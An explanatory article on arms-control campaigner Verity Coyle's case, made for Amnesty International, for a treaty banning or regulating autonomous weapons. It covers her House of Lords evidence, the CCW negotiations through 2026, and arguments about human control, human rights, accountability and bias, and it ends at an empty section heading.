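# Verity Coyle and Amnesty International's case for banning autonomous weapons

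## Who is Verity Coyle, and what is the campaign for a treaty?

Verity Coyle is an arms-control campaigner and a deputy director at Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses by governments and armed groups. Previously, as Amnesty International's senior adviser on military, security and policing, she argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems (AWS), which, once activated, use sensor data to determine when and where to apply force without human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Coyle made the case most fully on 27 April 2023, before the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). She wants a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. No such treaty exists. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, and at their November 2026 conference they agreed to keep talking until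 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

### From the arms trade to autonomous weapons

Coyle came to autonomous weapons through her work on the trade in conventional arms. According to *Verity Coyle*, the Stimson Center's biography of its former fellow, she spent ten years at Amnesty International UK, where she led teams working on the 2010 elections in Myanmar and, from 2010 to 2013, on the negotiations for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). That treaty sets conditions on the international transfer of weapons, and it now serves as a precedent in the argument over AWS. In 2016 and 2017 she was a consultant to Oxfam International on a campaign about displacement. She then coordinated research and policy for Control Arms, the coalition that had campaigned for the ATT. There she ran the ATT Monitor, which tracks how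 states implement the treaty, and delivered its annual reports for 2018 and 2019.

Much of this work was technical. Coyle specialised in the link between arms exports and gender-based violence, and the work included a practical guide for the licensing officials who decide whether a shipment may leave the country. Her later evidence on AWS is also fairly technical, with frequent references to target profiles, activation periods and geographical limits.

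She returned to Amnesty to work at its International Secretariat in London, and was also a nonresident fellow of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. According to the Stimson Center, her work at Amnesty covered AWS, the Arms Trade Treaty, the wider arms trade, inhumane weapons and armed drones. Coyle also sat on the global steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on AWS.

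Coyle no longer works for Amnesty, though she is still often described as an Amnesty official. *Verity Coyle*, a Human Rights Watch staff biography, lists her as deputy director for arms in its Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, where she oversees work on landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas and autonomous weapons systems. The biography gives no starting date, but she introduced herself to the Lords as Amnesty's representative in April 2023 and was at Human Rights Watch by May 2026. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, quotes her under the Human Rights Watch affiliation. *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure*, a Human Rights Watch statement of 8 September 2026, gives her full title.

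Coyle probably moved late in that period. Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* describes Wareham as advocacy director of the former Arms Division until 2024, and then as deputy director of the new, merged division, where she managed the arms programme. Human Rights Watch now lists her as a former deputy director. Coyle seems to have taken over that job, which would place her arrival between 2024 and May 2026. Either way, Coyle spoke for Amnesty when she addressed Parliament in 2022 and 2023, and Human Rights Watch's publications from those years are not her statements.

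### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The dispute is about handing a machine the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, whatever else it does by itself. A drone that flies its own route but waits for a person to choose the target is not an autonomous weapon.

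When Lord Grocott asked Coyle what a killer robot was, she described a process and declined to tie it to any type of weapon. Sensors gather information. The system then calculates whether that information matches a target profile, a pattern such as heat, shape or speed that someone set beforehand. If it matches, the system applies force without anyone intervening. The person who switched the system on knows what kind of target it will attack, but may not know which specific target or when.

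On this view, a weapon's hardware does little to determine whether it is an AWS. *The story so far*, a timeline by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, gives the example of the KUB-BLA, a small exploding drone that Russia reportedly used in Ukraine in 2022. An operator can steer it to a target by video link. It reportedly also has an onboard guidance system, and if that system attacks whatever fits a target profile without a person's approval, the drone is an AWS.

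The definition also does not require artificial intelligence. A heat sensor wired to a gun would meet it. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who testified beside Coyle, said that automatic weapons such as landmines have been around for a long time, and that the capacity to learn and adapt troubled her more. A treaty drafter has to choose between a rule for learning machines, which would miss simpler weapons, and a rule for the process Coyle described, which would cover weapons that navies already use. Lord Hamilton of Epsom immediately named one, the Phalanx guns on Royal Navy ships, which respond to incoming rockets and aircraft without human intervention.

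Coyle had just told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the parts of the process had not quite come together yet, which is hard to reconcile with Phalanx. The closest example she gave was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone whose autonomous functions an operator can turn on or off. Alexander Blanchard, the third witness, pointed out that a United Nations report had already identified the Kargu-2 as the first AWS in use, though it was unclear whether anyone had used it in its autonomous setting. He said manufacturers tend to market a system as fully autonomous because that sells, then revise the specifications after bad publicity. But the ICRC, writing for the 2026 conference, called autonomous weapons "already a reality".

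States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Taddeo accused some of them of cynically setting the threshold so high, close to science fiction, that they can build and test these weapons without having to call them autonomous. An earlier Lords committee made a milder form of this complaint about Britain in 2018, when it recommended that the government bring its definition into line with other countries'.

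### War law and human rights law

Coyle's case rests on two bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs armed conflict, and it permits soldiers to kill but limits how. They must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. International human rights law (IHRL) protects people from states at all times and governs the police. Under IHL, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. Under IHRL, a police officer who shot a suspect who posed no threat would violate the right to life.

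A weapon that a state could justify using on a battlefield might be unlawful at a protest or a border. Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer and senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, says in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the use of autonomous weapons "will not be limited to war" and will extend to law enforcement and border control. Coyle also told the Lords that these weapons threaten the right to life and the right to a remedy in both armed conflict and peacetime.

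A treaty based on international humanitarian law alone would bind armies in wartime but change little for police forces.

### Geneva and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW has protocols that each restrict one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and campaigners have long hoped for one on AWS. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss AWS, and representatives of 87 countries attended the first meeting in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to do the detailed work. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled for lack of money, and the group met that November instead. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text the group adopted at its last session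 before the 2026 review conference does not fully reflect the progress made at that session but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The GGE can draft elements of an instrument, but the parties decide whether to negotiate one. They hold a review conference roughly every five years. The seventh ran from 16 to 20 November 2026, and nobody expected it to produce a treaty. Edwards (2026) explained in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that delegates were to consider whether to start negotiations and whether the result should be legally binding.

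By custom the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a negotiating mandate or have a paragraph struck from a report. According to Stop Killer Robots' timeline, a small group of states relied on the consensus requirement on the last day of the GGE's 2021 session to block any move towards regulation, and the final report made no recommendations. States can also challenge the campaigners' access to meetings. In May 2023, three weeks after Coyle gave evidence to the Lords, a GGE meeting ran past its formal closing time and Russia asked for civil society and the ICRC to leave the room.

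In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, states vote. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to finish their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". In Geneva, one opponent could have blocked that resolution. But it does not oblige anyone to negotiate. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic accuses Russia of having "abused" consensus to hold up an instrument on AWS. Russia could reply that every party has the same veto.

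### Amnesty's part in the campaign

Stop Killer Robots began in October 2012, when representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign together for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. Stop Killer Robots calls Amnesty a co-founder and a current member of its steering committee. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* also describes Human Rights Watch as a founding member, so Coyle's move took her from one founder of the coalition to another.

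Amnesty's secretary-general, Salil Shetty, called for a pre-emptive ban at a summit in Geneva in 2017, although Computer Weekly's 2018 report *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reads as though Amnesty had only just given the campaign its support. Amnesty's 2018 statement put unusual stress on policing. Its spokesperson, Rasha Abdul Rahim, said that people had largely overlooked the likelihood of police using AWS, and pointed to existing drones that could fire electric-shock darts, tear gas and pepper balls. Amnesty named France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom among the governments opposed to binding prohibitions. Firstpost's *Ban killer robots before it is too late* reported that at least 26 states wanted an outright ban by then, and identified the consensus requirement as a likely obstacle.

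Coyle had no visible part in that statement and, judging by the dates, was probably still at Control Arms. Amnesty already held the position she later argued for.

By 2021 Amnesty's demand had become much more detailed than the plain ban of 2012. With Stop Killer Robots it launched a petition that November asking governments to negotiate a law that would keep force under human control and prohibit machines that target people. Amnesty also wanted regulation of other systems with autonomy in their critical functions. More than 17,000 people had signed the petition by the time the CCW's sixth review conference met in December. Piasecka, who wrote *Towards a ban on killer robots* as an Amnesty campaigner, describes the two organisations handing over a placard representing the signatures on the opening day. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reported that the conference ended without agreement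 after opposition from states including Russia and the United States.

As a senior adviser and steering-committee member, Coyle was responsible for helping to run the coalition and for presenting Amnesty's position to governments and legislators. She presented it in two appearances at Westminster.

### The two parliamentary hearings

On 7 September 2022 Coyle gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal body of MPs and peers. Stephen Metcalfe MP and Lord Clement-Jones chaired the meeting. Big Innovation Centre's record of it, *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022), reports that Daniel Clarke of the defence technology company Rebellion Defence argued that precision weapons had made war safer for civilians. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, doubted that AI would change warfare much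 within ten years. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, and Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held views closer to Coyle's. Taddeo also spoke. Coyle said that machines might fail to read the intention behind a person's actions or to tell civilians from combatants. She criticised the government's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, published three months earlier, for not supporting a treaty.

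The Lords committee was more formal. The House had appointed it in January 2023 to examine the use of AI in weapons systems, and Coyle's session was its fourth. The thirteen members included Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, who presided. Several had held defence posts: Lord Browne of Ladyton had been defence secretary, Lord Hamilton a minister for the armed forces, and Lord Houghton of Richmond chief of the defence staff. Lord Clement-Jones, who had co-chaired the 2022 meeting, was also there.

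Coyle was the only campaigner among the three witnesses. Taddeo taught at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Blanchard, a political theorist, worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Both held ethics fellowships linked to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, but neither came to defend the weapons. Taddeo first told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that AI systems are hard to predict, that this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what they do, and that they repeat their mistakes on a larger scale than people can. Lord Lisvane asked whether better knowledge of the technology would justify less caution. "Quite the contrary," she replied, saying the unpredictability was intrinsic. Nobody on the panel was there to make the military case, so committee members pressed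 Coyle on what the Royal Navy would have to give up.

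## What does Coyle want banned, and what would stay lawful?

Coyle's definition covers many more weapons than she wants to ban. The treaty would cover weapons that use the process she described to the Lords, in which sensor data is matched to a target profile and triggers force. The legality of a weapon within that scope would depend on whether people can control it and whether it attacks people.

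Campaigners deliberately define autonomous weapons broadly. In a statement that Elizabeth Minor delivered in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the characterisation broad and to set prohibitions and obligations within it. Under a narrow definition, a state could escape every rule by arguing that its weapon was not autonomous, a tactic Taddeo had complained about.

### Two bans and a set of duties

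In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Coyle said she wanted the instrument to require states to keep force under meaningful human control. It would ban systems that nobody can use with such control and systems that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay lawful under conditions. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

A weapon can fall under one ban but not the other. One that spends a month searching a province for tanks to attack might be impossible to control, even though it never targets people. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a fifty-metre strip might be very predictable, but Coyle would still ban it because it targets people.

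Coyle's ban on targeting people would presumably cover stun weapons as well as guns. She told the committee that a swarm of machines that only immobilised people could still be "highly oppressive".

### What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is a vague phrase, and Coyle was most specific about it when Baroness Hodgson of Abinger asked how to guard against interference and malfunctions. Coyle said states should ban systems whose effects people cannot adequately predict, control or explain. She named four relevant factors: the target profile, the area of operation, the period of activation and machine learning in the field.

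The profile matters because a sensor registers only a signal, and different things can produce the same signal. Blanchard thought that a metal object flying at a ship at 600 miles per hour was very probably what the system identified it as. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a harder case, in which a civilian bus carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike, but looks the same in both uses.

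The risk of such a mistake grows with both the area covered and the time the weapon is active. If civilian objects that happen to fit the profile turn up at a steady rate, the expected number of false matches is roughly that rate times the area times the hours of activation, so doubling both the area and the hours quadruples it. During a long activation, the commander's knowledge of who is there also goes out of date.

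If a weapon learns during a mission and changes its own targeting parameters, engineers have not tested the version that attacks. Coyle objected to systems that change "mission critical parameters independently", which doesn't seem to rule out systems that engineers retrain at base and test again.

Taddeo said that AI is intrinsically unpredictable. If so, limits on area and time work mainly by simplifying the weapon's surroundings. She told the committee that a fully autonomous weapon in submarine warfare might pose little risk of indiscriminate harm, while the streets of Ukrainian cities contain many more things that could affect how a machine behaves.

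None of this requires a person to approve each shot. People would exercise most of this control beforehand, when they choose the target profile and set the boundary and time limit. That makes Coyle's demand more practical and a bit weaker than the campaign's slogans suggest.

### The Phalanx exchange

Lord Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx. She cited the two bans and said that this was "a different use of weaponry". He pointed out that an aircraft attacking a Royal Navy ship would have a human being in it. Coyle replied that missile control systems were already in place and operated under IHL. Lord Lisvane said, "So your answer is that you would ban it," and Coyle answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

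A few questions later, while answering Lord Sarfraz, Coyle corrected what she had said about Phalanx: "I misspoke." She explained that the gun works within a very defined time and space, that its crew can switch it on and off, and that it does not learn or change its parameters. It would therefore come under the treaty's positive obligations, "not a complete ban".

The correction is reasonable, but it does not answer Hamilton's objection. Coyle's reasons are all about control. Hamilton objected to the ban on targeting people, and a gun can kill a pilot even when its crew fully controls it.

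"Targeting humans" could mean at least two things. If it means attacking anything with a person inside, the ban would cover Phalanx whenever it fires at a crewed aircraft, as well as autonomous attacks on most tanks and warships. If it means using a target profile that represents a person, Phalanx would stay lawful, because it responds to an incoming object whether or not anyone is on board.

The ICRC's proposed treaty language takes the narrower reading. It would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws mines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles. Coyle probably had something similar in mind, since she told Baroness Hodgson that missile defences should have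 narrowly defined "profiles of military objects". She never put it that way to Hamilton, though it would have been a better answer than the one she gave.

The narrower reading has an awkward result: an autonomous weapon could lawfully destroy a tank with its crew inside but not shoot the soldier walking beside it. The ICRC's defence is largely practical. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It is harder to justify giving the tank crew less protection on grounds of human dignity, which Coyle also invokes.

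### The Kargu-2 and the weapon that retunes itself

The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone and Coyle's closest example of a killer robot, could be lawful or banned depending on how it is used. If a person chooses and approves the target, it is not acting as an autonomous weapon. If its operator turns on the autonomous functions and gives it a target profile that represents people, Coyle would ban that use, however small the area or short the flight. If the profile represents armoured vehicles instead, whether she would ban the use would depend on how much control people had over it.

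A drone whose autonomous functions can be switched off is hard to regulate by treaty. Coyle called for a ban on autonomous weapons "being able to target human beings", which, read literally, would outlaw the drone even with those functions off. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people, so a state could keep a drone designed to attack vehicles as long as nobody used its autonomous mode against people. Coyle's ban, read literally, would cover many more weapons, but the ICRC's would be harder to verify because wreckage may not reveal which mode the operator chose.

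Blanchard's account of the United Nations report on the disputed use of the Kargu-2 in Libya supports the claim that a weapon can pick out and attack a person by itself. It does not establish that a Kargu-2 ever did so.

Coyle's simplest case for a ban is a weapon that changes its own targeting parameters in use. She would ban it even if it attacked only radar stations, because the person who switched it on could not say what it would target an hour later.

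### Lord Houghton's alternative

Lord Houghton, the former chief of the defence staff, told Coyle and the other witnesses that he too wanted to do away with killer robots, by "maximising our exploitation of AI". He warned that if jamming or deceiving an enemy's technology counted as an ethical problem, all of warfare might be unethical.

His main argument separated three jobs that AI can do: informing a decision, making it and carrying it out. Militaries already let machines do all three when a ship defends itself, he said, because the target is technically simple to recognise and there is very little time. Legal responsibility stays with the person who delegated the authority. Targeting directives, rules of engagement and training already heavily regulate the battlefield, and the weapons that worried the campaigners "would not be permitted". For weapons that leave no time for proper human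 involvement, he proposed that external boards approve them after repeated tests had shown a fail-safe record of, say, 99.9%, so that commanders would not have to judge the technology during a fight.

Taddeo agreed with part of this proposal but objected that nobody yet had the criteria such a board would apply. She also worried that the law would hold officers responsible for systems they neither controlled nor understood.

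Blanchard's reply concerned Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. Upgrades may give an AI system functions that its reviewers never examined. He said the US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change but does not define the term. Passing a review also means only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful; whether a particular attack is lawful still depends on where and how someone uses the weapon. Houghton's 99.9% figure also means little if the weapon was tested at sea and is used in a town.

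Lord Lisvane moved the session on before Coyle could respond. She had already told Lord Grocott that IHL was not enough because such combinations of systems did not exist when states wrote it. That is not a strong argument by itself, since general rules often apply to things their drafters never imagined.

A better reply is that national reviews bind states unevenly. According to an automatic UN transcript of the last day of the GGE's 2026 session, Türkiye put on record that it was not a party to Additional Protocol I and that each state should conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations. Coyle's example was the Kargu-2 drone, which she said Türkiye had deployed. Houghton's system may work well for the British armed forces, but it does much less to control that drone.

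### "Involvement" or "control"

The British government's standard for these weapons was "context-appropriate human involvement". At the end of the session, Coyle called the government's opposition to weapons without such involvement a step in the right direction, but she objected to the word "involvement" and wanted "control" instead. She wanted the absence of human control to be a key defining feature of the weapons that the law prohibits.

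A person can be involved in an attack without controlling it in Coyle's sense. An engineer who sets a target profile in a factory is involved in every later attack, and a soldier who presses a launch button without knowing what the weapon will find is involved in the attack that follows.

The committee agreed with Coyle on the word "control". Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared on 1 December 2023. According to the summary in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee asked the government to embed human control at every stage of a system's life, particularly when targets are selected and attacked. The peers also called for operational definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, and for swift agreement on an effective international instrument, though they left open whether it should be a treaty or non-binding. They would prohibit systems that do not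 comply with IHL, but their four headline proposals do not include a separate ban on targeting people.

The government had replied to the report by the time the House debated it on 19 April 2024. In the debate, Lord Lisvane gave the response "two cheers" (Hansard, 2024). He welcomed a commitment to "meaningful human control" and to human accountability throughout a system's life. By his account, the government had accepted the campaigners' phrase. It still refused to adopt an operational definition, and would not commit to an international instrument because it considered existing IHL sufficient.

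Lord Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, thought some expert witnesses had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one. He still called the need to preserve human agency perhaps the committee's most important finding.

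Lord Hamilton, who complained that the committee had heard from too many people from Stop Killer Robots, recalled that when peers asked them about Phalanx, "they said that this did not apply to that". His account is close to Coyle's corrected position but omits her first answer and her conditions. He added that he would be surprised if the navy were not using Phalanx autonomously in the Red Sea, where Houthi missiles were a constant threat. Coyle's treaty would probably allow that use.

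### How close the 2026 text comes

The GGE adopted its set of elements for a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition in paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari analyses this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

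This is close to the process Coyle describes. According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated the group's understanding of the paragraph before the adoption. On that understanding, a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon may fall outside the definition if people have picked out the particular enemy formation it attacks, but it falls inside if they have specified only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. On that reading, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, as it is under Coyle's definition.

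Sari objects that the wording may cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text only requires them to be "operating together", so a sensor somewhere in a military network might count as part of a weapon. The text is also narrower than Coyle wanted in one respect. It concerns lethal weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover the swarm she describes, which only immobilises people.

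The drafts' provisions on control came to resemble Coyle's 2023 evidence closely. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, lists limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon in time. But it introduces these measures with "should". Under the draft, states would guard against learning in the field, whereas Coyle would ban weapons that learn this way. The draft also says a system must not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers were uneasy about the word "significantly".

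Even the position of the word "human" was disputed. The drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without "meaningful". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later Türkiye used the phrase "control and human judgment", and said that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control of a weapon. Coyle's answer on Phalanx shows that she could accept not requiring constant direct control. But if the phrase creates no new standard, she would be left with little more than existing law.

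The text is also weak on possession. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch removed that paragraph on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records his reasons: some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Switzerland thought the revised draft still kept the logic of the two-tier approach and was the minimum needed to move forward.

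The final week's draft included a version of Coyle's ban on uncontrollable weapons, prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It did not include her ban on targeting people. The ICRC objected to that omission in August, and to the removal of an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements, which also mentions no ban on targeting people.

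Docherty had told the GGE that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this could wait for negotiations. Human Rights Watch took this position for tactical reasons, since an imperfect text could still have led to a treaty. The November conference then postponed the negotiations. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

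## Why does Coyle call these weapons a human-rights danger in war, policing and border control?

Coyle told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an autonomous weapon can be dangerous without being lethal. She gave the example of a swarm that kills nobody but immobilises people and automates surveillance. The Geneva talks are formally about "lethal" autonomous weapons, and Privacy International (2026) records a long-running objection that the word limits scrutiny.

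Coyle did not describe how the swarm would work, but small drones might film a demonstration and keep the footage while software compares each face or movement with a target profile. When someone matched, a drone would fire an electric-shock dart at them without any officer having decided that this person should be stopped.

The swarm could violate several rights even if everyone survived. Coyle listed the rights at stake outside armed conflict as life, security of person, and freedom from torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Shocking someone who poses no threat could breach the last two. *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction* (Sabeh, 2025), written for Amnesty's American section, adds the rights to liberty and peaceful assembly. Sabeh also objects to less lethal machines, arguing that good policing depends on human relationships between officers and the public.

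Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), co-published with Harvard Law School's clinic, treats these rights most fully. A peaceful assembly can include pushing and shoving, and protesters may wear hoods, helmets or gas masks. A few violent people do not make everyone else's protest violent. The swarm would have to distinguish a person who started a fight from one acting in self-defence. Even if the government never used the swarm, fear of it might keep people at home.

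The surveillance also affects the right to privacy. Human Rights Watch argues that even developing AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance, because training them takes so much data. That is plausible for a weapon that recognises people, but much less so for one that recognises incoming missiles.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly. But it was describing systems that can use lethal force, so even that rule might not cover Coyle's swarm.

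### The right to life

Police may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. To follow these rules, an autonomous weapon would have to recognise a real threat from cues such as tone of voice, try to calm the person down before using force, and judge how much force the threat justified. In her 2022 evidence, which the Big Innovation Centre published, Coyle said that machines would "never be able to replicate" all the human characteristics this requires.

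It is hard to defend the claim that a machine could never defuse a standoff as a person could, because AI systems already hold fluent conversations and keep improving. In 2025, Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of such a machine. It also makes an argument that depends less on the limits of AI, which is that someone facing an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the system may mistake their fear for aggression.

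In war, international humanitarian law largely determines which killings violate the right to life, so campaigners could make much the same case against using these weapons there without mentioning human rights. The right to life adds much more to the case against using them in policing.

### The right to a remedy

When a state violates someone's rights, that person is entitled to a remedy, which may include an investigation, a prosecution and compensation. Coyle told the Lords that autonomous weapons raise "fundamental accountability gaps".

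The argument starts from the rule that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator often could not foresee what an unpredictable weapon would do, and nobody can punish a machine. Suing the manufacturer may also fail. In the United States, Human Rights Watch says, defence contractors are generally immune from lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

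Lord Houghton answered that responsibility stays with whoever delegated authority to the machine. This is partly right, since prosecutors could charge a person who used an autonomous weapon intending to kill unlawfully, and a state can pay compensation without convicting anyone.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on AI used to support military decisions, also slightly weakens the argument. It says that an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects lacks the information that the law of war requires. If so, deploying such a weapon is itself a wrongful act, and the person who ordered it can be held responsible.

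A narrower gap remains when an operator uses a well-tested system within its limits and it still kills the wrong person. Convicting the operator would be unfair, but without a conviction the victim's family may see nobody held responsible. The same can happen after a soldier's honest mistake, although a court can at least ask the soldier why they fired.

### Human dignity and the Martens clause

In a November 2021 Amnesty International UK statement, Coyle called letting machines make life-or-death decisions "an assault on human dignity". She said it would intensify "digital dehumanisation" by reducing people to data points.

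Human Rights Watch argues that respect for a person's worth depends on how someone decides to kill them, as well as on whether the killing is otherwise lawful. It says that whoever decides must understand the value of a life and what its loss means, which a machine cannot do, so even an autonomous weapon that never hit the wrong target would violate human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death.

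Coyle connected this to the Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under the clause, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in situations no treaty covers. A state therefore cannot assume that it may do whatever treaties do not forbid. Coyle said only that autonomous weapons raise "concerns" under the clause, which was prudent because lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon. Anyone who used it that way would also have to show that killing by machine offends the principles of humanity, which is the point in dispute.

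Some philosophers doubt that dignity distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. Dieter Birnbacher, for example, has argued that it makes little difference to victims whether a person or a machine attacks them. An artillery crew shelling a map reference does not consider the worth of each person there. A soldier who kills out of hatred understands what a life is but still shows the victim no respect.

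Campaigners can reply that the artillery crew at least decided to attack that place at that moment, and could have refused. Human Rights Watch also cites research on soldiers' deep reluctance to kill and argues that compassion restrains people in a way software cannot reproduce. But this second reply concerns how many people die, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that machines do not kill out of fear or anger, so their lack of emotion could prevent some deaths as well as cause others.

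The dignity argument seems more convincing against police use than against military use, because the law already expects a police officer, unlike a gunner, to assess the individual in front of them.

### Bias, opacity and AI intelligence

Coyle told the Lords that AI can bring bias into decisions about life and death. If developers train a system on unrepresentative data, it may make more mistakes about some groups than others. In a weapon, those mistakes injure or kill people. An operator who cannot see how the system reached its result may never notice that some groups are misjudged more often.

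Much of the campaigners' evidence comes from facial recognition. Piasecka wrote for Amnesty in 2021 that such technologies "systematically fail to recognize" women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial gender-recognition systems, whose error rates never exceeded 0.8 percent for light-skinned men but were above 20 percent for darker-skinned women in one system and above 34 percent in the other two.

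These figures are old, and guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying an individual. They are good evidence that companies have sold very uneven products, but they don't reliably show how often a system built in 2026 would pick the wrong person, so they can't support a claim as sweeping as Piasecka's.

More recent cases concern how people act on a facial recognition match. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by the civil liberties network INCLO, describes a woman who spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Maryland police had obtained warrants for her arrest, and nobody had checked whether she could plausibly have been at the scene. The American Civil Liberties Union included her in a list of such cases published in April 2026, and most of the people on it are Black. The list can't show how often searches go wrong, because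 it leaves out those that went right. But better software would not stop people from acting on a match without checking it.

More data does not always correct an AI model's mistakes. Human Rights Watch describes a researcher's test of a model that a weapon could use. The weapon would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because the model predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. Further data increased the model's confidence in this wrong prediction.

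Lord Mitchell asked the witnesses about AI that analyses intelligence that may later inform the use of a weapon. Coyle said the same problems arise whenever such analysis informs targeting. She wanted to know whether people control the system, whether they can audit it, whether its training data is representative, and who would answer for a "catastrophic miscalculation". Blanchard, who was less worried, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he could not imagine a military deploying an autonomous weapon based on AI-generated intelligence without first checking the intelligence, though he said he might be totally wrong.

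A year later *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated the names of tens of thousands of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch's account of the report, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike and often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew some identifications were wrong.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, so the treaty Coyle described to the Lords would not cover it. But if the reporting is right, the approval was close to a formality. Human Rights Watch now wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have safeguards in place.

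### From armies to police forces

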